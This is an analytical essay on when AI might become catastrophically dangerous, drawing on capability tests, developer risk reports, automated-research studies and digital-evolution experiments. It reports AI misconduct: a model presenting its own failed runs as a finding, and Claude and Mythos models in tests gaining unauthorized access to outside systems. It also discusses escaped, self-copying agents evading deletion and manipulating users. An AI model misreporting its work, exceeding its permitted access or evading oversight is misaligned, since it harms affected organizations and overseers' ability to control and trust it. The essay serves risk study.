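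The remaining weaknesses are mostly in judgment. In Epoch's October test, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues say that if a human had handed in any of the work, it would have been rejected or sent back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but gave them so little room to answer that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The models are improving, however. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step.

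Mollick found the same pattern in Fable 5.2. He asked it to turn a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into an engaging website. It did scholarship, design and coding that he thinks would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week slog, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Mollick had to point out each problem, which the model then fixed within minutes.

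This kind of weakness matters for the superiority view because an AI trying to evade human control for months could not ask people whether its plan looked sensible, and one that mistakes its own blunders for discoveries would probably give itself away. That reassurance is uncertain, though, since a team of agents could check one another's work, and nobody has shown that staying hidden takes the same judgment as building a good website.

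### Has the danger followed?

Grey and Segerie write that "more capable AI systems create larger–scale risks", and they draw a curve of risk rising with capability. They describe the curve as illustrative, so it shows the theory and not measured data. Nobody can measure catastrophic risk directly, and the nearest substitute is the judgment of people who have examined particular models in detail.

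Anthropic has published such judgments about its own models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models of summer 2025 and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by a model would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering models up to July 15, raised the rating from very low to low, but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support the lower rating. By Anthropic's own assessment, then, the danger rose slightly with capability but remained low.

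The evaluator METR reviewed that rating in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to give its models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

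This is the best evidence so far that danger depends on capability. If the models are safe mainly because they can't yet do catastrophic harm, that protection weakens with every improvement. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. Fable 5.2 came out four months after the report's cutoff, so neither the rating nor METR's agreement covers it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

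Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The finding of "limited capabilities" also doesn't settle which capability matters. A model might be too weak to outwit people or too weak to survive outside the company's computers, and supporters of the two views would interpret the finding differently.

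### Hacking came first

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company said this skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not from training specifically for it. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that the successor, Mythos 5, was also limited to a small group of partners. The public got Fable 5, which has the same base model as Mythos 5 but stricter safeguards.

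Later tests showed how such a skill can do damage even when nobody intends it. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs.

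Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems during tests. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe. Most of those transcripts didn't involve hacking, so the low rate of such cases is not an estimate of how often a hacking agent would misbehave.

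Restricting access gains time, but perhaps not much. Epoch researchers gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, the published security fixes for Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users. Software makers often publish a fix before all users have received it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. In an offline test, the model built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, without human help. Each attack was a webpage that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The researchers could not do the same with Chrome. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity.

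So far this hasn't brought a visible wave of attacks. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) cites Epoch data showing that cyber incidents stayed flat after the release of Fable 5 in June. But four months is a short time, defenders use the same tools, and a capable attacker might avoid being noticed.

Mythos Preview fits neither view neatly. Its skill at breaking into computers grew out of general capability, as one would expect on the superiority view, but it appeared while AI was still worse than professionals at much ordinary work. Waiting for all-round superiority before taking precautions would have meant acting too late. The model also didn't need to copy itself or evolve to become hazardous, because a person with access and bad intentions could have used it to do harm. A third kind of threshold, set separately for each dangerous skill, is therefore plausible, although breaking into computers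 is still a long way from mass death or a lasting loss of human control.

### Why the quiet so far settles little

No AI has caused a catastrophe, and both views can explain why. On the superiority view, AI has not yet surpassed people in enough of the ways that matter. On the evolvability view, no population of AI systems has yet established itself and begun to adapt beyond human control. The lack of a catastrophe would be evidence against either view only if AI had already crossed that view's threshold, and even then the evidence would be weak.

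Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI has crossed the threshold, and that crossing it brings a 10 percent chance of catastrophe each year. A year without catastrophe is then 90 percent likely if AI has crossed the threshold and practically certain if it hasn't. After one such year, the probability that AI has crossed it drops from 50 percent to 0.45/0.95, or about 47 percent. Learning much this way would take many such years, and AI would have to stay the same throughout.

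Uneven progress also makes it hard to say when AI would have surpassed humans in general. AI has already surpassed the best humans in mathematics, but it matches professionals on about two in five freelance projects and remains below the standard for employees on Epoch's office tasks. A rule that applied once AI beat people at *most* things might therefore take effect years before one that required it to beat them at *everything*. AI might become dangerous at some other time, because an average across tasks gives hacking no more weight than graphic design.

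## Can AI improve itself, and would the improvement run away?

An AI system with enough skill at AI research could improve all its other skills too, unlike a system whose skill is in hacking or graphic design. Good's "intelligence explosion" depends on this. AI can already improve itself in limited ways, and it has probably sped up research at Anthropic. Whether that speed-up would lead to further speed-ups depends on how fast research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and on how much of the work still needs people or scarce computing power.

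### Three kinds of self-improvement

The word "self-improvement" covers three different processes. In the most modest, an agent rewrites its own prompts, tools or memory, while the weights of its underlying model stay the same. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, includes the example of Live-SWE-Agent, a programming agent that changes its own tools during a task. The changes give the agent better tools but don't make it more intelligent.

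In another process, a program searches for better agents by producing many variants, testing them and building on those that do well. The most ambitious process is automated research, in which AI does the work that leads to the next model, such as devising training methods, writing code and running experiments. Of the three, only automated research normally changes the weights.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, on its own and from a fairly vague prompt. This isn't yet a self-improvement loop, because the new model would have to be better at research than the one that built it, and a smaller model probably wouldn't be. Anthropic said in June 2026 that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help, had not yet happened.

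### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the rewrite would help. For real software, such proofs are practically impossible. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple programming agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The agent runs on a "frozen" model, meaning one whose weights never change. The system then repeats these steps:

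1. It keeps an archive of all the working agents so far, including mediocre ones.
2. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favoring agents that score well and have few offspring. In a simplified version of the rule, each agent's weight is its score divided by one plus its number of offspring. An agent that scores 40 percent and has three offspring then gets a weight of 10, while one that scores 30 percent and has none gets 30, so the weaker but less explored agent is three times as likely to be the parent.
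3. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it does well it gets more of them, up to 200 on SWE-bench, a widely used set of problems in Python software.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench. The best agent solved 50.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 percent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The new features were fairly ordinary, such as viewing part of a file instead of the whole, making several attempts at a task, and having another model pick the best attempt.

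The gain on Polyglot looked larger during the search, when the researchers used only 50 tasks and the rate rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent. This is expected when researchers pick the best of many agents on a short test, because the top score usually reflects luck as well as ability. The SWE-bench result also comes from a subset of the tasks, so it may be partly due to luck too.

Better programmers aren't necessarily better at improving themselves, so Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. Its gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents in the full system also made better modifications. In another version, without the archive, each agent could build only on the latest one, and a single bad change held back all later agents. The archive let the full system recover from such setbacks, as it did after two dips in performance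 in the best agent's line of descent.

This is real self-improvement, but it isn't runaway. The researchers report a continuous rise, not an accelerating one, and acknowledge that the frozen model limits how much the agent can improve. The improvements also carried over to other models. When run on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. A line of agents could therefore keep its gains when someone swapped in a better model.

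The process is Darwinian, but people directed the selection by choosing the tests and writing the rules for copying. The agents also couldn't change how the system chose parents or kept its archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two other systems with fewer such limits, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

### When improvement would run away

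A simple model shows what a runaway requires. Let *K* be all the research effort that has gone into AI software so far, and let software efficiency, meaning how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power, equal *K*<sup>*r*</sup>. Doubling the accumulated effort then doubles efficiency if *r* is 1, and raises it by less if *r* is lower.

If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The effort that AI supplies is therefore proportional to efficiency, and *K* grows at a rate proportional to *K*<sup>*r*</sup>. Each doubling of *K* takes twice as much new effort as the last, since going from 1 to 2 takes one unit and going from 2 to 4 takes two. But AI supplies that effort 2<sup>*r*</sup> times as fast, so each doubling takes 2/2<sup>*r*</sup>, or 2<sup>1−*r*</sup>, times as long as the one before.

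With *r* at 1.2, that is about 0.87 times as long, so progress accelerates. With *r* at 0.8 it is about 1.15 times as long, and progress slows down even though AI does all the work. Here is how ten doublings would go if the first took a year:

| Value of *r* | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten | Rise in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 4,096-fold |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | 1,024-fold |
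| 0.8 | 3.5 years | 20 years | 256-fold |

If *r* stayed at 1.2 forever, the doublings would get so short that infinitely many would fit into about 7.7 years. No real software can become infinitely efficient, so *r* would have to fall at some point. The model doesn't predict when, and the timing would determine whether the runaway ended slightly above human ability or far beyond it.

The starting pace matters as much as *r*. If the first doubling took a month instead of a year, ten doublings with *r* at 0.8 would take only about 20 months. Even a slowing loop could therefore transform AI faster than governments could respond, while an accelerating loop that started slowly could give them years of warning.

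Researchers can estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) considers values from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. At the low end, each doubling would take 1.5 times as long as the last, and at the high end only a sixth as long. This range is too wide to show whether improvement would run away. One reason for the uncertainty is that AI companies have hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced the gains.

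### Would computing power hold it back?

AI research needs experiments as well as researchers, but the model includes only the researchers. Experiments take computing power and time no matter who designs them. If waiting for experiments takes up 40 percent of a project, even infinitely fast AI researchers could finish it only 2.5 times as quickly, because they would still have to wait for the experiments.

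In a milder version of this objection, clever researchers can partly make up for scarce computing power by choosing better experiments. Doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips might then raise useful effort by about 62 percent (a factor of 2<sup>0.7</sup>). Improvement would run away only if 0.7 × *r* were greater than 1. An *r* of 1.2 would no longer be enough, since 0.7 × 1.2 is 0.84, and each doubling would take about 1.12 times as long as the last.

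One reply is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This reply is strong if small experiments are a good guide to large models, but weaker if researchers have to test their ideas at close to the size of the latest model, which keeps growing. Anthropic also expects computing power to matter in the end. In its scenario of full self-improvement, as The Decoder describes it, only computing power limits the pace.

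Economists' models also disagree significantly, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). Some predict that automated research would compress many years of progress into months.

### How much has AI sped up research so far?

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. This is level 4 on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works entirely alone). None of the work Anthropic measured reached level 5.

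The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26 percent figure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and separate Claude models assigned the ratings. Anthropic was therefore using its own product to rate its own product, from records that outsiders can't see. The figure also measures work rather than progress, so if the 26 percent consists mostly of routine tasks, people may still be responsible for nearly all the important discoveries.

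METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is better evidence because outsiders made the judgment. METR took no payment. It had the equivalent of two and a half people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

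The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls that judgment substantially uncertain.

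Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent progress from accelerating further. This finding bears directly on the objection about computing power, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, which itself relied on Anthropic's data. Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so they probably weren't just confirming what they already believed. Still, a bottleneck that hardly matters at twice the old pace could become serious at ten times.

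Measures of individual productivity are weaker evidence. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the period from 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR (Kwa, 2026) infers from this that AI has more than doubled a researcher's total output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. In a survey by METR (2026), participants reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI tools, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR gives tentative reasons to think that even the lower figures are too high.

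### Can agents do research that has no score to raise?

The Darwin Gödel Machine always had a numerical score to raise. Much research has no such score, and the researcher has to decide what would answer the question and notice when an approach has failed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of work by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose findings they couldn't look up. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, additional credit for experiments, and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

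The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had proposed research directions much like those of the human researchers, but dismissed them after testing them on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers warned them about many of the problems that the human graders later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

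This result doesn't depend on any AI company's ratings, but the graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are a very small sample, although repeating one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

Agents have done much better on research that does have a score. Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents beat expert humans at such tasks, including speeding up the training of small language models and using weaker models to train stronger ones. A program scored the work, so the results don't depend on anyone's opinion. But a fixed score can't show whether an agent would choose a good research question, or recognize when an approach has failed and it should start over.

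Claude can lead a quarter of the research work at Anthropic, even though similar models do very badly at open-ended research on their own, because people there choose the questions and call off the failures. In June, according to The Decoder, Anthropic put the human share of decisions about direction at less than 10 percent. Even a researcher who makes only one decision in twenty might stop a month of wasted experiments. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues got this kind of decision wrong.

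While people have to make such decisions, they are another bottleneck, and the simple model of a runaway doesn't yet apply because it assumes that AI does all the research. This could change soon. In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR describe the abilities most relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Failures from the summer are therefore a poor guide to what the next models will do.

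### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to take over these decisions within about a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

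METR's report was the group's biggest reason. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Attributing 80 percent of METR's twofold speed-up to AI on a logarithmic scale gives this figure, since 2<sup>0.8</sup> is about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in the group's most aggressive forecasting model, the chance of an effect this large by November was under 4 percent.

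Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 requires making each employee much more than 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. In the earlier example, where doubling the number of researchers raised useful effort by only 62 percent, AI would have to make researchers more than twice as productive to achieve that speedup.

Their simpler methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", or its judgment about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's graph of how much of its work AI has automated gives late 2027, and people's reports of their own productivity give mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the 1.7 figure.

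The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share many of their sources. METR's estimate and the automation graph both describe a single company, Anthropic, which supplied the data for the estimate and whose models rated the tasks in the graph. The forecasters also concede that people's reports of their own productivity may be too optimistic. If Anthropic's recent progress is unusual, or its index overstates that progress, several of the dates would be too early.

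The group also changes its mind quickly. Earlier in the year, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved member Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo still gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is reasonable, but shifts this large within months suggest that the next report could move the date by another year in either direction.

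### Does the loop need general intelligence first?

Lifland and colleagues treat superhuman ability at research and superhuman ability at everything as separate milestones. A company could hand all its research to an AI that is bad at law or diplomacy. AI research also suits AI unusually well, because nearly all of it happens on computers, many experiments give numerical results, and the developer provides the money and the chips. The research AI could then develop more general systems, since a better training method can also improve a model at law and diplomacy. On this account, self-improvement could start before AI surpasses humans at everything, and that general superiority would be a result of it.

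The failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed suggest that the specialist would have to be fairly general already. Their agents wrote good code but managed time and money badly, misjudged what was worth publishing and stuck with approaches that weren't working. These weaknesses aren't specific to AI research, and an agent that overcame them would probably also be better at running a business. Skill at AI research alone could still start the loop, but it would probably have to be broader than a chess program's skill at chess.

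Not every improvement would carry over to other tasks. When Zhang and colleagues tested the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench against Polyglot, it solved 28.9 percent of the tasks, about twice the original agent's 14.2 percent. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench, where it solved 24.5 percent of the tasks, compared with the original agent's 20.0 percent. If gains carry over this unevenly even between kinds of programming, a loop that selected only for research results might make AI much better at research but only slightly better at persuading people or running machinery.

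Someone who holds the superiority view therefore has reason to want precautions earlier. Once AI can keep improving itself without people, general superiority might follow within months, so waiting for it before acting would leave little time. This is why several developers' safety policies include a threshold for automated research.

The evolvability view is concerned with more modest abilities than automated research. Automated research needs a data center and, for now, people who keep paying for it, so an agent that had escaped onto a few rented servers could do little of it. It could much more easily rewrite its own tools and notes. The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could already do that with two simple tools and a model from 2024.

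## Why might catastrophic risk begin when AI can copy itself and evolve?

A single escaped agent that rewrites its own notes on a few rented servers would probably do little harm. On the evolvability view, the danger begins when such agents multiply and differ from one another, because people will delete the ones that are easy to find and the rest will keep copying themselves. None of the agents has to be smarter than a person or have goals. Experiments with self-copying programs have confirmed that this kind of selection produces parasites and cheats. Nobody has shown that it could cause a catastrophe, and the argument that it could rests on comparisons with viruses, locusts and other living things.

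### What makes AI evolvable

Evolution can act on any part of an AI system that is copied, altered and selected for success. Some parts already evolve under supervision. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a summary of the paper by Müller and colleagues, mentions Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which use evolutionary methods to improve prompts. Another system, AutoML-Zero, evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some core ideas of machine learning.

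These are breeder scenarios, in which people choose the test and control the copying. Breeders get what they test for, which may not be what they wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from the field, describes simulated creatures that researchers selected for their average speed over ten simulated seconds. The researchers hoped for walking or crawling but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. They could still see what had gone wrong and change the test.

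In an ecosystem scenario, a variant spreads if it leaves more copies than its rivals, and nobody sets a test it must pass. It might leave more copies because it is useful, because its users can't bring themselves to delete it, or because it hides well. Müller and colleagues expect selfish behavior to be the default here. In this debate, "selfish" refers only to effects on copying, so a program can be selfish without having intentions.

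They don't claim that AI has reached this point. According to The Brighter Side of News, they consider two thresholds unresolved: AI systems still depend on people to maintain them, and developers' deployment rules still limit open-ended evolution. The April paper also said that known agents could not fully replicate themselves. In their July reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves, though they called this "not yet a consequence of evolution".

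### What evolved in Tierra

The best evidence that open selection produces selfish behavior comes from Tierra, a simulated computer that the ecologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s. Short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Random errors change some of their instructions. When the memory fills up, the system deletes programs, generally starting with the oldest. Ray gave the programs no goal. A variant became more common simply by making more copies of itself before the system deleted it.

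Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions. Ray (1995) explains that 48 of them only marked places in the code, such as the program's beginning and end. The typical parasite that evolved from it had 45 instructions. It had lost the instructions for copying and used those of a neighboring program instead. If the work of copying is proportional to length, a parasite could make almost 1.8 times as many copies as the original in the same processor time. Nobody had programmed parasites to use other programs' instructions, but they spread because copying them took less processor time.

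In the arms race that followed, some hosts became immune by re-examining themselves before each replication, which made parasites lose track of their own size and location. According to an account in the archive of Ars Electronica, a festival of digital art, this immunity used up some of the hosts' processor time. In some runs, the parasites then got around the immunity by evolving the same self-examination. Other hosts became "hyperparasites", which let parasites in and then used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves. Ray reports that programs later appeared that could reproduce only in cooperating groups, followed by cheats that invaded the groups.

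*Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* describes parasites that also arose in a series of models after Ray's, and in laboratory experiments with RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Selection for exploitation is therefore well established, even among replicators with no intelligence.

Tierra is still far from a dangerous AI. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) explains that the simulation began with a hand-crafted program that could already replicate, so we can't learn from it how easily an AI would gain that ability. The programs exploited one another but never people, and Ray could end a run whenever he liked.

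Tierra also gives mixed evidence on complexity, which is central to the milestone that Müller and colleagues propose. In *An Approach to the Synthesis*, Ray reasoned that evolving machine code should be able to generate any level of complexity. But Tierra's readme file, archived on DiscMaster, lists a 22-instruction program as the smallest non-parasite that evolved to copy itself. Selection had shortened the code by almost three-quarters, because short programs are quicker to copy. In Avida, a later platform, digital organisms evolved more complex functions, and conflict between hosts and parasites encouraged this. But Avida's designers had also rewarded the organisms for performing logic tasks, so they partly directed the selection.

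If the pressure that shortened Tierra's programs acted on escaped AI, it might favor small models over clever ones, because small models are easier to move and take less compute to run. That would slow the rise toward superhuman intelligence without making the copies any easier to delete.

### Why AI might evolve faster than living things

An AI agent could pass on what it has learned by writing it into the notes, code or weights that its copies receive. Human parents pass on their genes but not the muscles they have built up, so a blacksmith's children aren't born with strong arms. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals inherited traits this way.

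AI systems can also acquire whole components from one another. Developers already exchange *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that change what a model can do, and merge the weights of different models. Müller and colleagues compare this to bacteria that pick up a gene for antibiotic resistance from an unrelated species, without needing a lucky mutation of their own. AI might even plan its changes. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the biologist Rob Brooks explains the idea that a language model could predict which function it needs to survive, then find suitable code and build it in.

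Copying is also fast. An agent that copied itself every hour would go through about 8,800 generations in a year, as many as humans go through in about 200,000 years. Hendrycks stresses in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that evolution depends on the number of generations, not how long they take.

Rapid copying speeds up adaptation only if something selects among the variants in each generation. If people search for rogue copies once a month, the copies that hide well become more common relative to the others only twelve times a year, however often they all copy themselves. Testing variants takes time even in the laboratory, which is why the Darwin Gödel Machine needed about two weeks for its 80 rounds.

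Planned change also brings the evolvability view closer to the view that general intelligence marks the threshold. An agent must already be a good programmer and a fair strategist to work out what threatens it, find code that would help and install that code without breaking itself. A population of much simpler agents would have to rely more on luck and would evolve more slowly.

### Does imperfect control select for escape?

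The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research states that any imperfect attempt to control the reproduction of AI systems will select most strongly for traits that enable escape. Antibiotics similarly kill vulnerable bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply.

Suppose there are a million copies of an agent and 100 of them are evasive, perhaps because their notes include an instruction to keep a backup under a false name. In each round, every copy makes one more copy, which inherits its notes. People then remove 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only 50 percent of the evasive ones.

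| | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Evasive share | Share of all copies that the sweep removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% | |
| After round 1 | 19,998 | 100 | 0.5% | 99% |
| After round 2 | 400 | 100 | 20% | 99% |
| After round 3 | 8 | 100 | 93% | 89% |

The evasive copies have come to dominate the population without increasing in number. The sweeps have also become less effective, and a fourth would remove only 54 percent of the copies. This supports the claim by Müller and colleagues, quoted by Boudry, that imperfect containment "is bound to undermine its own efficiency".

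But the same three rounds have cut the population from a million to 108. Selection for evasion does not by itself mean growth, and the survivors will multiply only if they copy themselves faster than people delete them. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as a general mathematical account of evolution, shows why the two can come apart. If copies inherit a trait exactly, the average of that trait changes in each round by

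Cov(*w*, *z*) / mean(*w*)

Here *z* is 1 for an evasive copy and 0 for an ordinary one, and *w* is the number of copies that each leaves after the sweep, which is 1 for an evasive copy and 0.02, on average, for an ordinary one. In the first round, the share of evasive copies rises by 0.49 percentage points, from 0.01 to 0.5 percent. If every copy left ten times as many survivors, the share would rise by the same amount, although the population would end up ten times as large. The equation depends only on how many copies each one leaves relative to the others, so a population can become steadily better at evasion while it dies out.

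A hard sweep also slows the appearance of better evaders. Suppose one in 100,000 new copies happens to evade people better than the 100 survivors do. A million copies would produce about ten such improvements per round, while the 100 survivors would produce about one every thousand rounds. The delay would be much shorter if the survivors could plan their changes instead of waiting for chance. This is one reason the speed of AI evolution matters so much to this argument.

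More forceful control does not always backfire more. *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, a paper on drug resistance in cancer, reports a widespread belief in agriculture that farmers can slow resistance by using chemicals to contain pests rather than eradicate them. Its analysis also favors containment for some cancers, but for others the standard aggressive treatment, even when it fails, takes longer to fail than containment would. Nobody knows which policy would suit rogue AI, because nobody has yet had a population of it to control.

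How people remove agents also affects which ones survive. If they delete agents one at a time by looking for suspicious behavior, the agents that look innocent survive. If they cut the power to an entire data center, they shut down every copy inside it, evasive or not. Hiding then gives no advantage, but having copies in several data centers does.

### How a virus manipulates a dog

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research uses the rabies virus to show that an organism does not need superior intelligence to harm or manipulate another. The virus has only five genes and no brain. It infects a dog's brain, often makes the dog aggressive and collects in its saliva, so a bite passes the infection on. The virus did not need to understand dogs for this to evolve, because variants that had these effects reached more hosts and were favoured by natural selection.

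AI could exploit human weaknesses in the same blind way. Müller and colleagues mention our appetite for sugar and our desire for affection and attention, which they think language models can already exploit. An open-weight companion chatbot, for example, might circulate in thousands of versions, with users passing on the ones they feel most attached to. Versions that made people feel guilty about leaving would spread, even if nobody intended this and no version could explain why it worked.

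The rabies example shows that a system can harm people without outwitting them, but it is a much weaker guide to how bad the harm could get. Rabies kills thousands of people a year, according to Aditham, Radford and colleagues (2025), which is terrible but does not threaten civilization. Humans have also had a vaccine since 1885. Intelligence does not make a person immune to the virus, but it allowed people to learn how the disease spreads and prevent it.

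Plague would be a better precedent for scale. In the fourteenth century, a bacterium killed roughly a third or more of the people in Europe, when nobody knew that bacteria existed. This was a catastrophe by almost any definition, and it required no intelligence. But the survivors rebuilt their societies, and the bacterium had the advantage of a long evolutionary history in animals, which AI lacks. AI has learned about people from their writing, which might teach it manipulation faster than evolution could, but that ability would come from training rather than natural selection.

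### From harm to catastrophe

An AI population could also harm people by using up resources they need, even if it manipulated no one. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* lists energy, computing power and data as the shared resources. The biologist Rainey (2023) warned that self-replicating AIs could spread uncontrollably and deplete the earth's resources.

Limited resources and detection would curb the growth of escaped agents, much as food shortages and predators curb the growth of rabbit populations. If 1,000 agents doubled in number every month and each needed one kilowatt of electricity, after 20 months there would be about a billion of them, using more than a quarter of the world's electricity. But they would run short of chips and money long before they reached that number, and the owners of the computers would notice the bill. The Hungarian institute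 says that an efficiently self-replicating system will sooner or later divert vital resources, but calling the system efficient assumes that it has already overcome such limits.

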